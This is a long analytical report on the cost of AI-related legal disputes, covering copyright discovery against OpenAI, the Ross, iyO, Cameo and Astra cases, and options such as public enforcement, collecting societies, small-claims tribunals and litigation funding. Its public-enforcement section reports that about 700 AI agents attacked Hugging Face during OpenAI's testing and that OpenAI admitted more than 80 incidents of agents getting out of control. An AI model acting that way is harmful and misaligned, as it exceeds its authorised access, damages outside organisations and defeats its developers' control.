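OpenAI called the allegations "blatantly false" (O'Brien and Noveck, *News outlets urge judge to sanction OpenAI in high-stakes AI copyright fight*, 2026). It told the court that it had spent "hundreds of hours and millions of dollars" on producing evidence (MLex, *OpenAI says news outlets' sanctions motion seeks to 'rewrite history'*, 2026). It also accuses the Times of deleting evidence of its own use of OpenAI's models. In January 2026, Wang turned down most of the publishers' requests for wider discovery. But if the publishers are right about Project Giraffe, the sandbox was largely a waste of time and money. They count at least 14 motions and 11 hearings on these disputes, which helps explain the size of the Times's legal bill.

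### What the discovery produced

The chats have so far helped OpenAI more than the publishers. *OpenAI opposes the news publishers' summary-judgment motion* (PayAuthors, 2026), on a site that tracks these cases for authors, summarises OpenAI's brief from October 2026. OpenAI said its expert had found 24 cases of verbatim copying in the 20 million chats, about one in 830,000, and that the publishers' own experts had found similarly low rates. Microsoft reported a looser measure for its Copilot chatbot. Of 8.2 million chats, 59,545 (about 0.7%) shared at least 16 words with the news publishers' content, according to *Microsoft says Copilot chat logs undercut New York Times copyright claims* (Abu-Fadel, 2026).

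The publishers object that OpenAI replaced about a tenth of the 20 million chats because of deletions and processing errors. This objection probably isn't enough to save their case on copying by users, because even if the missing two million chats had 100 times as much copying as the rest, the total would be fewer than 300 cases. Their stronger objection is that the sample contains too few chats in which ChatGPT looked up articles on the web. It can paraphrase those articles closely without repeating them verbatim. A low rate of copying in chats also doesn't show whether OpenAI trained on the articles.

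Internal messages may be the publishers' best evidence. In unsealed documents, Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, wrote that publishers faced an "existential threat" from AI products that were "largely substitutive" (Abu-Fadel (2026), in *Unsealed OpenAI emails bolster NYT copyright case*). The publishers could not have found this by searching an index or prompting a model, and it bears directly on market harm, for which the writers who sued Meta had little evidence.

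Both sides asked Stein in September 2026 to decide the main issues without a trial. The publishers' motion covers only training, which OpenAI defends as fair use. The publishers' claims involve 10.8 million works, according to Rijo (2026) in *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times*. OpenAI disputes who owns millions of them and whether they are registered, so the publishers now have a lot to prove about their own works. They also had to withdraw a study after OpenAI showed that their lawyers had funded it without disclosing it. Stein accepted 56 briefs from outsiders on November 6, according to Hendrix (2026) in *Friends of the Court Flock to the OpenAI Copyright Fight*. He had not ruled by mid-November.

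A creator who wins a court order for evidence may still not get it promptly. In the remaining part of *Kadrey v. Meta*, which concerns how Meta shared pirated books, the authors said in October 2026 that the court had twice ordered Meta to produce records of the commands its staff typed while downloading. PayAuthors' *Authors say Meta has produced no server command logs from its torrenting* (2026) reports that Meta was still searching for the records.

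### Claims that failed or shrank

ANI, a large Indian news agency, sued OpenAI in the Delhi High Court in November 2024 and asked for an interim order against the use of its news. The court refused the order on July 24, 2026. It said ANI's examples of ChatGPT's answers could not show that the models had memorised ANI's work, because the examples dated from after OpenAI had trained the models. Since ChatGPT can look up recent news on the web, a claimant who wants to prove training has to rule that out, for instance by testing older articles with web search switched off.

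Better examples might not have been enough, because the court also thought, at this stage, that both the training and the web lookups were fair dealing, the Indian counterpart of fair use. It added that its decision would have no bearing on the final outcome.

Getty Images, which licenses photographs, sued Stability AI in London with evidence that its pictures had been used in training. Some of the generator's pictures contained distorted Getty watermarks, and Stability admitted training on at least some of Getty's pictures. But UK copyright law covers only copying in the UK, and Getty dropped its training claims in June 2025, near the end of the trial. According to the Copyright Alliance, Getty said that its evidence of copying in the UK was weak and that Stability had offered no witnesses with the right knowledge. That November, the court rejected Getty's remaining copyright claim because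 the model did not store copies of the pictures, and Getty won only a narrow point about its trademarks. Getty isn't a poor claimant, and its chief executive had said it was spending millions of dollars on this one dispute.

Evidence from a model's output can still win a case. On July 31, 2026, a court in Munich ruled against the music generator Suno in a suit by GEMA, which collects royalties for German songwriters. According to the Copyright Alliance, the court found that Suno's output replicated GEMA's songs and that the model contained copies of them. Suno can appeal. This kind of proof works well for famous songs because many copies are online and models memorise them more easily than an obscure novel.

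### Proposals to move the burden

Lawmakers have proposed several ways to make developers disclose what they used, or to assume that they used a work unless they show otherwise.

| Measure | What it does | Status |
|---|---|---|
| TRAIN Act (US) | Lets a copyright owner subpoena training records without suing first | Introduced in the Senate in July 2025 and the House in January 2026, and still a proposal in late November 2026 |
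| AB 412 (California) | Lets an owner ask a developer whether it used the owner's registered works | The Assembly passed it in 2025, and the Senate put it off until 2026 |
| Training summaries (EU) | Make developers publish an outline of their training content | Law for new models since August 2025, with older models due by August 2027 |
| Presumption of use (France) | Presumes use if there are signs that make it plausible | The Senate passed the bill in April 2026 and sent it to the National Assembly |
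| Presumption of use (European Parliament) | Asks for a presumption against developers that fail to disclose | A resolution from March 2026 that doesn't bind anyone |

The TRAIN Act would help a single author most. She would declare in good faith that she believed a developer had used her book, and a court clerk would issue a subpoena requiring the developer to hand over copies of its training material or records that identify the works in it. If the developer refused, courts would presume that it had copied her book unless it proved otherwise. This might cost her a few thousand dollars in legal help, a small fraction of the cost of discovery. *How the next Congress will tackle AI copyright questions* (Giella, 2026) lists the Authors Guild and the actors' union SAG-AFTRA among the bill's supporters. Sponsors would have to introduce the bill again when a new Congress starts in January 2027.

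The EU requires developers to disclose much less in their training-data summaries. A developer has to describe its main datasets and list the websites it took the most from, generally the top 10% by volume. A national newspaper can probably find its site on that list, but an illustrator with a small website probably can't. The summary doesn't list individual works.

Developers' first objection is that their choice of data is a trade secret. xAI made this argument when it sued California in December 2025 over AB 2013, a law already in force that requires only a general description of training data. In March 2026 a judge refused to block the law while the case continued. The objection is stronger against the TRAIN Act, because a competitor that owned a single copyrighted manual could use it to request records. A rule that only required developers to say whether they used a named work would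 reveal far less, and AB 412 is closer to such a rule.

The next objection is cost, because no complete register of copyrighted works exists and a developer may have billions of web pages with no reliable record of who owns them. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group that also backs OpenAI on fair use, argued that AB 412 could crush small AI companies while the largest ones paid for compliance. That seems right if developers must identify every owner in advance. Checking for a particular book that its author has supplied is much easier, and if OpenAI had built such search tools by 2023, large developers can't plausibly call it impractical.

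The presumptions could also lead to false claims. Suppose a startup trains a chatbot only on licensed text, and the chatbot can summarise a novel because that text included reviews of it. A French court might treat the summary as a sign of use, and the startup would have to open its records to prove that the novel wasn't in its training data. A frontier developer could afford to do this many times, but a startup might pay the novelist to drop the claim. The European Parliament's version reduces this risk because a company that kept and disclosed proper records wouldn't face the presumption. The TRAIN Act allows courts to punish requests made in bad faith, which would deter some abuse but wouldn't stop an author who was honestly mistaken.

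None of these measures would have saved Getty's training claims in London, because Stability had already admitted using some of the pictures and Getty needed to prove where the copying took place.

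## Can a startup afford a legal fight with a larger company?

A startup usually has more money than a novelist or an independent researcher, but its monthly expenses use up that money and it needs investors to replace it. If a lawsuit scares investors away, the company can close years before a judge decides the case.

### *Thomson Reuters v. Ross Intelligence*

The best-documented example is Ross Intelligence, the legal-research startup that lost the first US appeal on AI training and fair use. According to Stevens & Lee's *Whether Training an AI Model on Copyrighted Content Is Fair Use*, students started working on it in 2014 to let lawyers ask questions in ordinary English and get passages from court decisions as answers. Thomson Reuters refused Ross a licence to use Westlaw because Ross was a competitor. Ross then bought about 25,000 memos of legal questions and answers from a contractor,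 whose staff had written many of them from Westlaw's summaries of decisions, called headnotes.

Thomson Reuters sued Ross in Delaware in May 2020. That December, Ross announced that it would close at the end of January 2021 because the lawsuit had left it unable to raise more money.

The case continued after Ross had stopped operating. In 2023, Judge Stephanos Bibas left most of the dispute for a jury. In February 2025 he changed his mind, rejected Ross's fair-use defence and ruled that Ross had infringed copyright in 2,243 headnotes, according to LegalTech Monitor (2025). The Third Circuit upheld his decision on September 29, 2026. Ross had appealed before the final judgment, as Law360's *Thomson Reuters Says DOJ AI Stance Doesn't Back Ross* notes, so the trial court still has to decide the remaining issues, including what Ross owes. Ross can ask the Supreme Court to take the case, normally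 by December 28, 2026.

Thomson Reuters is a large information company, not a frontier developer, and the appeals judges stressed that Ross's tool wasn't generative AI, according to Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight*. But the case shows that a startup can run out of money long before a court rules. Ross closed four years before the ruling on its main defence. In 2023 the judge still thought a jury might side with Ross, so an investor in 2020 couldn't have known how the case would end.

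Ross's closure is weaker evidence that a large company can put a startup out of business with a bad claim, because the courts have so far sided with Thomson Reuters. With unlimited money, Ross would have survived longer but probably still lost. The claim that the lawsuit kept Ross from raising money also comes from Ross itself. Many startups fail to raise money without being sued, and investors may have had other doubts about the product.

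Thomson Reuters kept litigating for more than five years after its competitor Ross had closed. It was unlikely to collect much from a defunct company unless an insurer paid, but it got a precedent it can cite against every later company that copies Westlaw. Galanter's theory of repeat players would predict this. Ross also kept the case going by appealing.

### Why investors stay away

Suppose a startup wants to raise $10 million and would be worth $50 million afterwards. The investor would get 20% of the company. Then a competitor sues, with an even chance of getting the startup's only product banned, and the defence will use $3 million of the new money. The company is now worth 0.5 × ($50 million − $3 million), or $23.5 million, on average. The investor would now need about 43% of the company in return for the same $10 million.

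The founders might accept that price to save the company. But a venture investor can put the money into a startup that nobody is suing and avoid paying lawyers to estimate the odds. A large company can pay for its defence out of revenue, so it doesn't need to persuade new investors that it will win.

### What an early injunction does

A startup that sues first can sometimes get a court order without waiting for the case to end. It can ask for a preliminary injunction, which restrains the other side until the case ends, or a temporary restraining order (TRO), an emergency version that a judge can grant within days. The startup normally has to show that it is likely to win, that it would otherwise suffer harm that money can't repair, that the balance of hardship favours it, and that the order is in the public interest.

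The judge decides mostly on written statements and a hearing, before most of the discovery that makes litigation expensive. The order also changes who suffers from delay. In the earlier cost model, the halfway point between the two sides' settlement positions was pD + (k − c)/2. If obeying the order until trial would cost the developer an amount L, the developer should be willing to pay up to L more to settle, and the halfway point becomes

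pD + (k − c + L)/2

If the developer values using a disputed name until trial at $4 million, the startup's bargaining position improves by $2 million. A developer with a large legal budget can still fight the case, but prolonging it no longer helps the developer.

### *iyO v. IO Products and OpenAI*

iyO is a startup with a $999 in-ear device that it calls an "audio computer". On May 21, 2025, OpenAI announced that it was buying io Products, a hardware company co-founded by the designer Jony Ive, for about $6.5 billion. The two names sound the same, and people at io knew of iyO from several meetings and a demonstration of its products. iyO sued on June 9 and asked for a TRO the same day. Judge Trina Thompson granted it on June 20, and OpenAI removed the io name from its website, according to Fortune (2025).

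iyO's theory was reverse confusion. In an ordinary trademark case, a newcomer benefits from a famous company's name. In reverse confusion, the newcomer is so much better known that customers think the older company's products belong to it. OpenAI's fame therefore strengthened iyO's claim. The judges compared how distinctive iyO's name was with how well known "io" had become, and the heavy press coverage of OpenAI's announcement counted in iyO's favour.

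OpenAI appealed, arguing that it had no product to sell and wouldn't have one for at least a year. The Ninth Circuit rejected this argument in *IYO, Inc. v. IO Products, Inc.* (2025), partly because OpenAI's video might itself be an infringing advertisement. The judges also accepted statements from iyO's chief executive and investors that the announcement had put the startup's fundraising at risk. The kind of investor worry that had helped to close Ross therefore helped iyO to win. The judges even counted the investors' reaction as slight evidence of confusion.

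The temporary restraining order (TRO) covered only products similar to iyO's, and in September 2025 iyO failed to have OpenAI punished for allegedly violating it. In February 2026 OpenAI said it had decided not to use the name and proposed either lifting the TRO or postponing the next hearing until 2027. iyO refused. Judge Thompson called the proposed delay a "red flag" because it would have put the hearing about a month before OpenAI's hardware might launch, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI’s ‘io’ Move Is ‘Red Flag’ in Trademark Suit, Judge Says* (2026).

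iyO had also found eight trademark applications for similar names by a company called Weynorth Limited, and asked OpenAI for documents about any connection. OpenAI objected without saying whether there was one. On the day of the hearing, it told the judge that the applications had been dropped four days earlier, which she declined to consider because OpenAI had raised it too late. She granted the preliminary injunction on April 23, 2026 in U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Plaintiff's Motion for a Preliminary Injunction* (2026).

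Mendes (2026) reported in *iyO’s trademark lawsuit against OpenAI and Jony Ive paused over settlement talks* that the judge paused the case in July so that the two sides could finish a settlement. 杨 writes in *OpenAI遭商标侵权诉讼，"Astra"名称引发法律纠纷* that they settled that month, but doesn't give the terms. The trial had been set for January 2028, about 18 months later.

A court order doesn't necessarily bring investors back. In early 2026, while the temporary restraining order was still in force, iyO told the court that it couldn't find new investors and was running out of money. OpenAI replied that iyO had produced no documents to support this and that any financial trouble had other causes. Judge Thompson didn't need to settle the dispute, because US trademark law presumes irreparable harm once the owner of a registered trademark shows that it will probably win. A struggling startup may therefore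 get an order without proving why investors turned it down.

### *Cameo v. OpenAI* and the Astra suit

Cameo sells personalised videos from celebrities. It was once worth a reported $1 billion, but by 2024 it was so short of money that it could pay only $100,000 of a $600,000 penalty it had agreed with US states. In autumn 2025 OpenAI gave the name "cameo" to a feature of Sora, its video generator, that put people's likenesses into AI-made videos. Cameo sued OpenAI on October 28 and got a temporary restraining order on November 21. Judge Eumi Lee replaced that order with a preliminary injunction on February 14, 2026, finding that Cameo would probably win the case (Bloomberg Law, *OpenAI Blocked From Using ‘Cameo’ Name in Sora Trademark Lawsuit*, 2026).

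OpenAI appealed in March but dropped the appeal the next month because it had closed Sora, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Drops Appeal of ‘Cameo’ Trademark Ban After Sora Shutdown* (2026). The main case was still going in October.

| Claimant | Name in dispute | Suit filed | First order against OpenAI | Position in October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| iyO | io | June 9, 2025 | After 11 days | Settled in July 2026 |
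| Cameo | cameo | October 28, 2025 | After 24 days | Injunction granted, case continuing |
| TradeSun | Astra | October 5, 2026 | None by October 7 | Just begun |

TradeSun, a California software company, says it has used the name Astra since 2021 for an AI product that reads and checks business documents, and registered it in 2022. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 and has since used the name for other products, such as Astra for Law, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI因GPT-6 Astra名称遭起诉，软件公司称早在2021年已使用该商标* (2026). TradeSun is suing to make OpenAI stop using the name and hand over profits. OpenAI says the suit has no merit.

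The fight over the name "Astra" could be much harder. OpenAI could drop "io" before it had a product to sell, and it could rename one feature of Sora fairly cheaply. Astra is the name of its flagship model, so L in the formula is far larger. That would strengthen TradeSun's bargaining position if it won an injunction, but it also gives OpenAI a reason to spend heavily to prevent one.

An injunction can also be more expensive to obtain when it would cause the defendant larger losses. Federal Rule 65(c) calls for the claimant to provide security, usually a bond, to cover those losses if the order later proves wrong. Judge Thompson didn't require a bond from iyO because OpenAI hadn't asked for one. If OpenAI could show that renaming Astra would cost $20 million, a judge might set a bond that TradeSun couldn't afford. Judges can set a lower amount, but a startup can't count on it.

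### Rights that are harder to enforce quickly

The claims that quickly led to court orders against OpenAI were about names. A judge can compare two names without seeing any training data, and the claimant has a certificate showing what it owns.

Copyright claims over training have gone differently. In March 2025 Judge Lee, who later ruled for Cameo, refused to stop Anthropic from training on song lyrics because the music publishers suing it had not shown irreparable harm. Copyright owners don't get the presumption of irreparable harm that helped iyO. The publishers were large companies with good lawyers, so the outcome probably differed because of the type of claim, not money.

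Evox Productions, the car-photograph company that sued Stability AI, Runway and others in July 2026 and then Midjourney, has some of the advantages of a class action because it owns so many pictures. If it proved that a developer had copied 100,000 photographs and each qualified for the ordinary minimum damages of $750, it would be owed $75 million. With a 50% chance of winning, a lawyer working for a third of that sum could spend up to $12.5 million and still expect to break even. The total depends on when Evox registered the pictures and whether the court counts each picture as a separate work or the whole database as one. Even so, a company in this position can probably find lawyers without paying them up front, though it may have to wait years for a ruling on fair use.

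Trade-secret claims are difficult at the start because the other company usually holds the evidence. Elon Musk's xAI had plenty of money when it sued OpenAI over eight employees who had moved there, but Judge Rita Lin dismissed the case in February 2026. She dismissed the rewritten version in June, this time without a chance to try again. She ruled that asking a new employee about past work isn't the same as encouraging theft, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Again Defeats X.AI Trade Secrets Suit Over Code, Ex-Staff*.

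iyO added trade-secret claims to its own case in March 2026, naming Tang Tan, OpenAI's hardware chief, as a defendant (MacTech (2026)). The case settled before the judge could rule on them. They may have given OpenAI a reason to settle even after it had abandoned the name, since they concerned the device itself.

Apple also accuses Tan and OpenAI of taking its secrets, and sued in July 2026. By October 13, a judge had ordered OpenAI to answer a limited set of requests for records and had allowed depositions of three people and the two companies, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Ordered to Respond to Expedited Discovery in Apple Trade Secrets Suit* (2026). iyO sent its first requests for documents six months after suing. It said OpenAI then refused to produce anything in response to 92 of them, while OpenAI said it had confirmed that most of the documents didn't exist. The cases differ too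 much to show whether Apple's money affected the outcome, but a company can use early depositions only if it can pay lawyers to take them.

A startup can also have more money than its opponent. According to Law360's *IYO, Inc. v. IO Products, Inc. et al*, iyO sued one of its former engineers in a California state court in July 2025, alleging that the engineer had given confidential information to a co-founder of io. An engineer facing that suit has even less chance than iyO of matching an opponent's spending.

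### Pressure outside court

Many AI startups build their products on a frontier developer's model through an API. They depend on the developer for prices, speed and access, and the developer may sell a competing product. In June 2025 Anthropic gave Windsurf, a coding startup, less than five days' notice before cutting most of its direct access to Claude models. OpenAI was reportedly about to buy Windsurf at the time, and Anthropic's co-founder Jared Kaplan said it would be odd to sell Claude to OpenAI. Windsurf had to find capacity from other suppliers. Anthropic restored Windsurf's access the next month, after Cognition bought the startup instead.

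Anthropic had an understandable commercial reason, and there was no lawsuit between the two companies. But a startup planning to sue its supplier would have to expect at least the same treatment. The developer might also raise its prices, allow fewer requests, or change its terms for everyone so that the startup's product no longer complies. Each of these could be legal, and if one broke the contract, a liability cap could limit the startup's claim to roughly what it had paid in fees.

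Startups can reduce this risk by writing software that works with several developers' models. That is easier for a customer-service chatbot than for a product that depends on something only one model does well.

A lawsuit also takes time and cash that a startup would otherwise put into its product. A company with $3 million in the bank that spends $250,000 a month has a year to find its next investment. If lawyers cost another $75,000 a month, it has about nine months. iyO won almost every important ruling in its dispute, which still took more than thirteen months to settle.

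Founders have to sit for depositions and read drafts, and may have to be careful about what they say in public. iyO's chief executive, Jason Rugolo, discussed the company on a podcast, and OpenAI quoted the interview in court to argue that iyO's device wasn't meant for ordinary consumers. Thompson thought OpenAI had taken the remarks out of context, but iyO still had to pay lawyers to respond. OpenAI also asked for documents about iyO's finances and its talks with investors. Courts can restrict who sees such records, but founders may not want a competitor's lawyers reading them at all.

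### Startups that test AI models

None of the companies in these disputes sells evaluation, security or safety tools for AI models. A startup that does would have the same chance as iyO if a developer took its registered name, but it is more likely to need a court's help after losing access to a model.

A startup that sues a larger developer for cutting off its access would usually claim breach of contract or an antitrust violation. A successful antitrust claimant gets three times its losses plus legal fees, which can attract lawyers willing to work for a share of the award. But the startup would need economists to show that the developer has power over a market. Even then, the Supreme Court held in *Verizon v. Trinko* (2004) that a monopolist is generally free to choose whom it deals with, apart from narrow exceptions. A developer that cut off a testing company could also argue that it was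 protecting its model from attack.

Even an early court order might not save the business. hiQ Labs got one against LinkedIn about two months after suing, but it had largely stopped operating by the time it lost on the contract claim. A testing startup would be in a weaker position than hiQ, which relied on public web pages, because only the developer can supply an unreleased model.

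## Which legal reforms and funding would narrow the gap?

When a smaller party can't afford a lawsuit, a government or a collecting society can bring the case instead. A new law or a cheaper forum can also make a claim worth pursuing, and a funder can pay the legal fees or a lawyer can volunteer. Most of these options help people who want to sue, but evaluators and watchdogs more often need help defending themselves.

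### Public enforcement

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on November 16, 2026 over the attack on Hugging Face, which lasted more than two days and involved about 700 AI agents. According to the California Attorney General's *It’s the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026), Bonta claims that OpenAI's testing is a public nuisance, meaning a danger to the community at large. He also claims that OpenAI broke the state's Unfair Competition Law, which bans unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices.

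Very few private parties could have brought this case. A private claimant under the Unfair Competition Law must have lost money or property, and one suing over a public nuisance must have suffered a special harm that the general public did not. Hugging Face might qualify, but a safety nonprofit alarmed by the attack would not. The attorney general doesn't have to show any loss and has lawyers paid from public funds.

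Bonta could also demand evidence before deciding whether to sue, whereas a private claimant normally has to file first. His office served an investigative subpoena on September 30, almost seven weeks before filing. In August, 15 attorneys general from other states, led by Iowa's, had already told OpenAI to preserve all its material on the attack, according to MLex's *US state AGs tell OpenAI to preserve materials related to Hugging Face* (2026).

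The investigation has already produced information that no evaluator could have compelled. OpenAI had publicly disclosed 27 cases in which its agents got out of control during tests. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that, according to the complaint, OpenAI admitted to the state that there were more than 80.

Even a state can struggle to get answers from a developer. In its complaint against OpenAI, California described the company's response to subpoenas as "just a smattering of publicly available information", some blog posts and a few dozen redacted messages (quoted in Johnson, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree*). OpenAI told the Associated Press that it had engaged constructively with the office of California Attorney General Rob Bonta, and that the suit singled it out over a problem every major AI lab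 had identified (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). A developer can also sue the enforcer, as xAI did when it challenged California's training-data law (Bloomberg Government, 2025, *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law*).

The fines could be trivial for OpenAI or very large, depending on how the court counts violations. Bonta wants $2,500 for each violation by each of two defendants, the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group. If the court counted 80 incidents as 80 violations by each, the total would be $400,000. If it counted every misleading statement to every user, the total could be far higher. In 2022 a California appeals court upheld about $302 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson for misleading marketing of pelvic implants, at $1,250 a violation. A court order to change how OpenAI tests its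 models would probably matter more than a fine.

Little of this money would reach the people the agents harmed. Penalties go to public funds. Bonta also wants restitution, but that returns money a company improperly took from people. *Legal risks mount for OpenAI* (Ruberry, 2026) reports that OpenAI had alerted more than 100 organisations to unauthorised activity. An organisation whose server the agents entered would mostly have lost staff time and money spent on repairs. It would have to sue for those losses itself, though it could use whatever Bonta's case makes public.

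The strongest objection to relying on public enforcement is that elected officials choose the cases. The Florida Attorney General's *Attorney General James Uthmeier files first nation state led lawsuit against OpenAI* describes a lawsuit over self-harm, violence and the collection of children's data. At least eight other states have sued OpenAI over harm to children and dangerous advice from ChatGPT. Voters readily understand these serious harms, which makes such cases much more attractive to officials than ones about a suspended research account or an excessive subpoena to a three-person nonprofit.

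People outside government can only ask California Attorney General Rob Bonta to act. Economic Security Project, an advocacy group, says a coalition wrote to him before OpenAI's planned stock-market listing to request an independent valuation of the OpenAI nonprofit's assets and a review of its governance. If he declined, the coalition would have no obvious way to force a valuation.

States can achieve a lot when they do act together. In August 2026, Bonta and a coalition of attorneys general announced a $17 billion settlement with Meta over social media's effects on children. The settlement includes an independent auditor to oversee compliance. Because its role is backed by a court, that auditor would be in a much stronger position than one that relies on a contract with the developer.

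### Private rights to sue

Most of the new AI laws leave enforcement to officials. Under California's SB 53, only the attorney general can seek penalties, which go up to $1 million per violation. However, employees who assess or manage catastrophic risks can sue under the law if their employer retaliates against them for reporting a danger, and a court can make the employer pay their legal fees. New York's RAISE Act also relies on the state's attorney general, who can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. It gives private parties no right to sue.

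The EU AI Act gives outside parties slightly more recourse. The European Commission enforces the rules on general-purpose models and accepts complaints from businesses that build on them. Under a separate EU directive, approved consumer organisations can also bring collective actions over breaches that harm consumers. Those actions might help thousands of chatbot users, but they don't obviously help an evaluator. In 2025 the Commission withdrew a proposed AI Liability Directive that would have made it easier to prove that an AI system caused harm. A newer product-liability directive, which EU countries must apply from December 9, 2026, covers software and lets courts order companies to disclose evidence. It compensates people for injury, damaged property and lost data, so it wouldn't help a researcher who lost only an account.

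Several US bills would go further. The TRAIN Act would shift the burden of proof to a developer that refused to disclose its training records. The AI LEAD Act, which Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced in September 2025, would let people harmed by a defective AI system sue its developer under federal law. A bill from Hawley and Senator Richard Blumenthal would let people sue over the use of their personal data or copyrighted works without consent, with minimum damages of $1,000. It would also prevent companies from using arbitration clauses or class waivers to block those claims. The AI Whistleblower Protection Act would protect contractors as well as employees, so it might cover some outside auditors. Any of these bills that Congress hasn't passed by January 3, 2027 will lapse.

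The main argument against such rights is that they encourage weak lawsuits. Suppose someone demands $100,000 from an AI startup and has a 10% chance of winning, and the startup would have to spend $105,000 to defend itself. The claim is worth only $10,000 on average, but the startup would save money on average by settling for anything below $115,000. A frontier developer could afford to fight a few of these claims to discourage the rest, so the startup is more vulnerable.

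This happened in California under the Unfair Competition Law, which Bonta is now using against OpenAI. Until 2004, anyone could sue under that law without having lost anything. A firm, the Trevor Law Group, sued large numbers of car-repair shops and restaurants over minor breaches and pressed them to settle. Voters then restricted private suits to people who had lost money or property. The change protected small businesses, but it also prevents a safety nonprofit from using the law against OpenAI today.

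A limited right to sue could avoid much of the abuse. California lets workers sue employers for labour-law penalties on the state's behalf, but they must notify the state first, and the state keeps most of the penalty. A similar rule for SB 53 would let a nonprofit sue when the attorney general was too busy or uninterested. It would need a limit on penalties, and probably a fast way to dismiss trivial claims. Evaluators would benefit more from a narrow right to sue over retaliation for responsible testing than from a general right to enforce safety rules, because the narrow right would give them a claim even if they had lost no money.

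### Collecting societies

A collecting society licenses many creators' works and shares out the royalties, as GEMA does for more than 100,000 German songwriters and music publishers. Members hand over their rights in advance, so GEMA doesn't have to find claimants after the harm, as the lawyers in the Anthropic case did. In 2022, its members agreed that it could reserve their works from AI training. Under EU law, a valid reservation takes works out of an exception that otherwise permits commercial text and data mining.

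GEMA sued OpenAI over song lyrics in November 2024. A year later, the Munich Regional Court largely granted GEMA's requests for an injunction, information and damages, but rejected its claim that ChatGPT had wrongly attributed altered lyrics to the songwriters (PwC Deutschland's *LG München* (2025)). OpenAI appealed, and Hogan Lovells' *GEMA v. OpenAI* lists the case as pending in Munich's higher court.

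GEMA's suit against the music generator Suno took a little over 18 months, from January 21, 2025 to the judgment on July 31, 2026. GEMA's *Court rules in favour of music creators* says that Suno hadn't answered repeated requests to take a licence. Suno was valued at $5.4 billion in its latest funding round, according to Music Business Worldwide's *Suno loses copyright infringement lawsuit brought by GEMA in Germany*, so few songwriters could have matched its legal budget. If GEMA's two cases cost €2 million (an assumed figure), each member's share would be about €20.

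GEMA also deliberately limited how much it had to prove by basing its case on six well-known songs, according to Complete Music Update's *Songwriter AI victory in Europe as GEMA beats Suno in copyright lawsuit*. The order covers only those songs, but the court's reasoning would apply to any other GEMA work in Suno's training data. CMS's *GEMA v. Suno* adds that nobody disputed that Suno had trained on the six songs, so GEMA avoided an expensive search for proof like the one the news publishers suing OpenAI have had to make.

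The Munich court also considered where the copying took place, the issue on which Getty's training claims had failed in London. It found that German law on collecting societies entitled GEMA to a judgment in Germany even over training in the United States, according to The Freelance's *German court finds ‘AI’ outfit liable for copyright* (2026). The judges then analysed the American fair-use doctrine over 30 pages and ruled against Suno under it. An American court wouldn't have to agree with their reading of American law.

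Martin Senftleben, a law professor in Amsterdam, said collecting societies' suits are more inclusive because little-known composers can be members too (DW's *German court rules that AI music firm violated copyrights* (2026)). Those composers can benefit, but a society that pays by use would still send most of the money to famous songwriters. The amount to be shared is not yet known, because the court hasn't set the damages Suno must pay and Suno was considering an appeal.

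The most serious objection is that members give up control. GEMA wants developers to pay for its members' music rather than keep it out of AI systems, and its proposed licence would charge a developer 30% of net revenue from the service. A songwriter who objects to AI training at any price would have to withdraw the relevant rights from GEMA, and might lose other income by doing so. A single society that controls most of a country's music can also charge high prices, which a startup would find harder to pay than OpenAI would.

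Koda, Denmark's music rights society, has a separate claim against Suno. American creators would find the model harder to adopt because the best-known US music societies, such as ASCAP, license public performances, not the copying of songs for training. Visual artists have even fewer existing arrangements to build on, though Copyright Alliance listed a Graphic Artists Guild webinar on collective licensing and AI in August 2026.

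### The Copyright Claims Board

The Copyright Claims Board, a small-claims tribunal at the US Copyright Office, has operated since June 2022. Three officers run it online, and parties don't need a lawyer. It can award up to $30,000 in a case, including statutory damages of up to $15,000 for each work that the owner registered in time. For works registered late, it can award statutory damages of up to $7,500 each and $15,000 in total, whereas a federal court would award none. This makes the Board particularly useful to illustrators who didn't register their pictures until they found them in a training set.

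Suppose an author has a 50% chance of winning $15,000 from the Board. After the $100 filing fee, her average gain is $7,400. In the earlier example, she lost $50,000 on average by suing in federal court over one book, even though she could have won $150,000. The Board often awards much less than the maximum, but she can accept that when filing costs only $100.

The Board can legally hear a claim against a US-based AI developer, but the developer has 60 days after service to opt out, without giving a reason. If it does, the claimant loses the first $40 of the fee and whatever she spent on service, and has to go to federal court or drop the claim.

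A frontier developer would almost certainly opt out of a Copyright Claims Board case. The Board's decisions don't set precedents, but if a thousand authors each won $15,000, the developer would owe $15 million. If it opts out, each author has to consider a lawsuit that costs about $125,000. The Board also might not suit a dispute over training, because it allows only limited exchange of documents, normally without depositions or expert witnesses, and can dismiss a claim it considers too complex. It is a more realistic way to pursue a small business that published a copied picture than to pursue the company whose model produced the picture.

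The Board had received more than a thousand claims by its third year, but fewer than one in ten had ended in a final decision on the merits. Many claimants failed to describe a valid claim or serve the other side properly, because even a simple procedure is too difficult for many people without a lawyer.

Congress can't easily remove the right to opt out. The Supreme Court held in *Feltner v. Columbia Pictures* (1998) that the Constitution gives parties a right to a jury when a copyright owner seeks statutory damages, and the Board has no jury. In England's small-claims track for intellectual property, which handles claims of up to £10,000, a defendant can ask the judge to move the case but can't refuse the cheap procedure outright.

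Evaluators can't use the Board to challenge a wrongful suspension, because that is a contract dispute. In California, they could sue for a refund in ordinary small-claims court, where individuals can claim up to $12,500 and lawyers generally can't represent either side. That might have suited Reid Southen, who lost subscriptions when Midjourney closed the accounts, but a refund of a few hundred dollars wouldn't have allowed the research to resume.

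### Litigation funding

A litigation funder pays a claimant's legal costs in return for part of any award, and normally gets nothing if the claim fails. Westfleet Advisors, a broker in this market, estimates that US commercial funders committed about $2.3 billion to new cases in 2024. Little of that is available for small claims, because funders commonly want likely damages of about ten times what they invest. A case with a $1 million budget would therefore need to be worth $10 million. Authors seeking the maximum statutory damages of $150,000 a book would need a claim covering 67 books. A startup with a strong trade-secret claim might qualify for funding, but an evaluator who wants an account restored would not, and neither would most defendants, because they would have no award to share.

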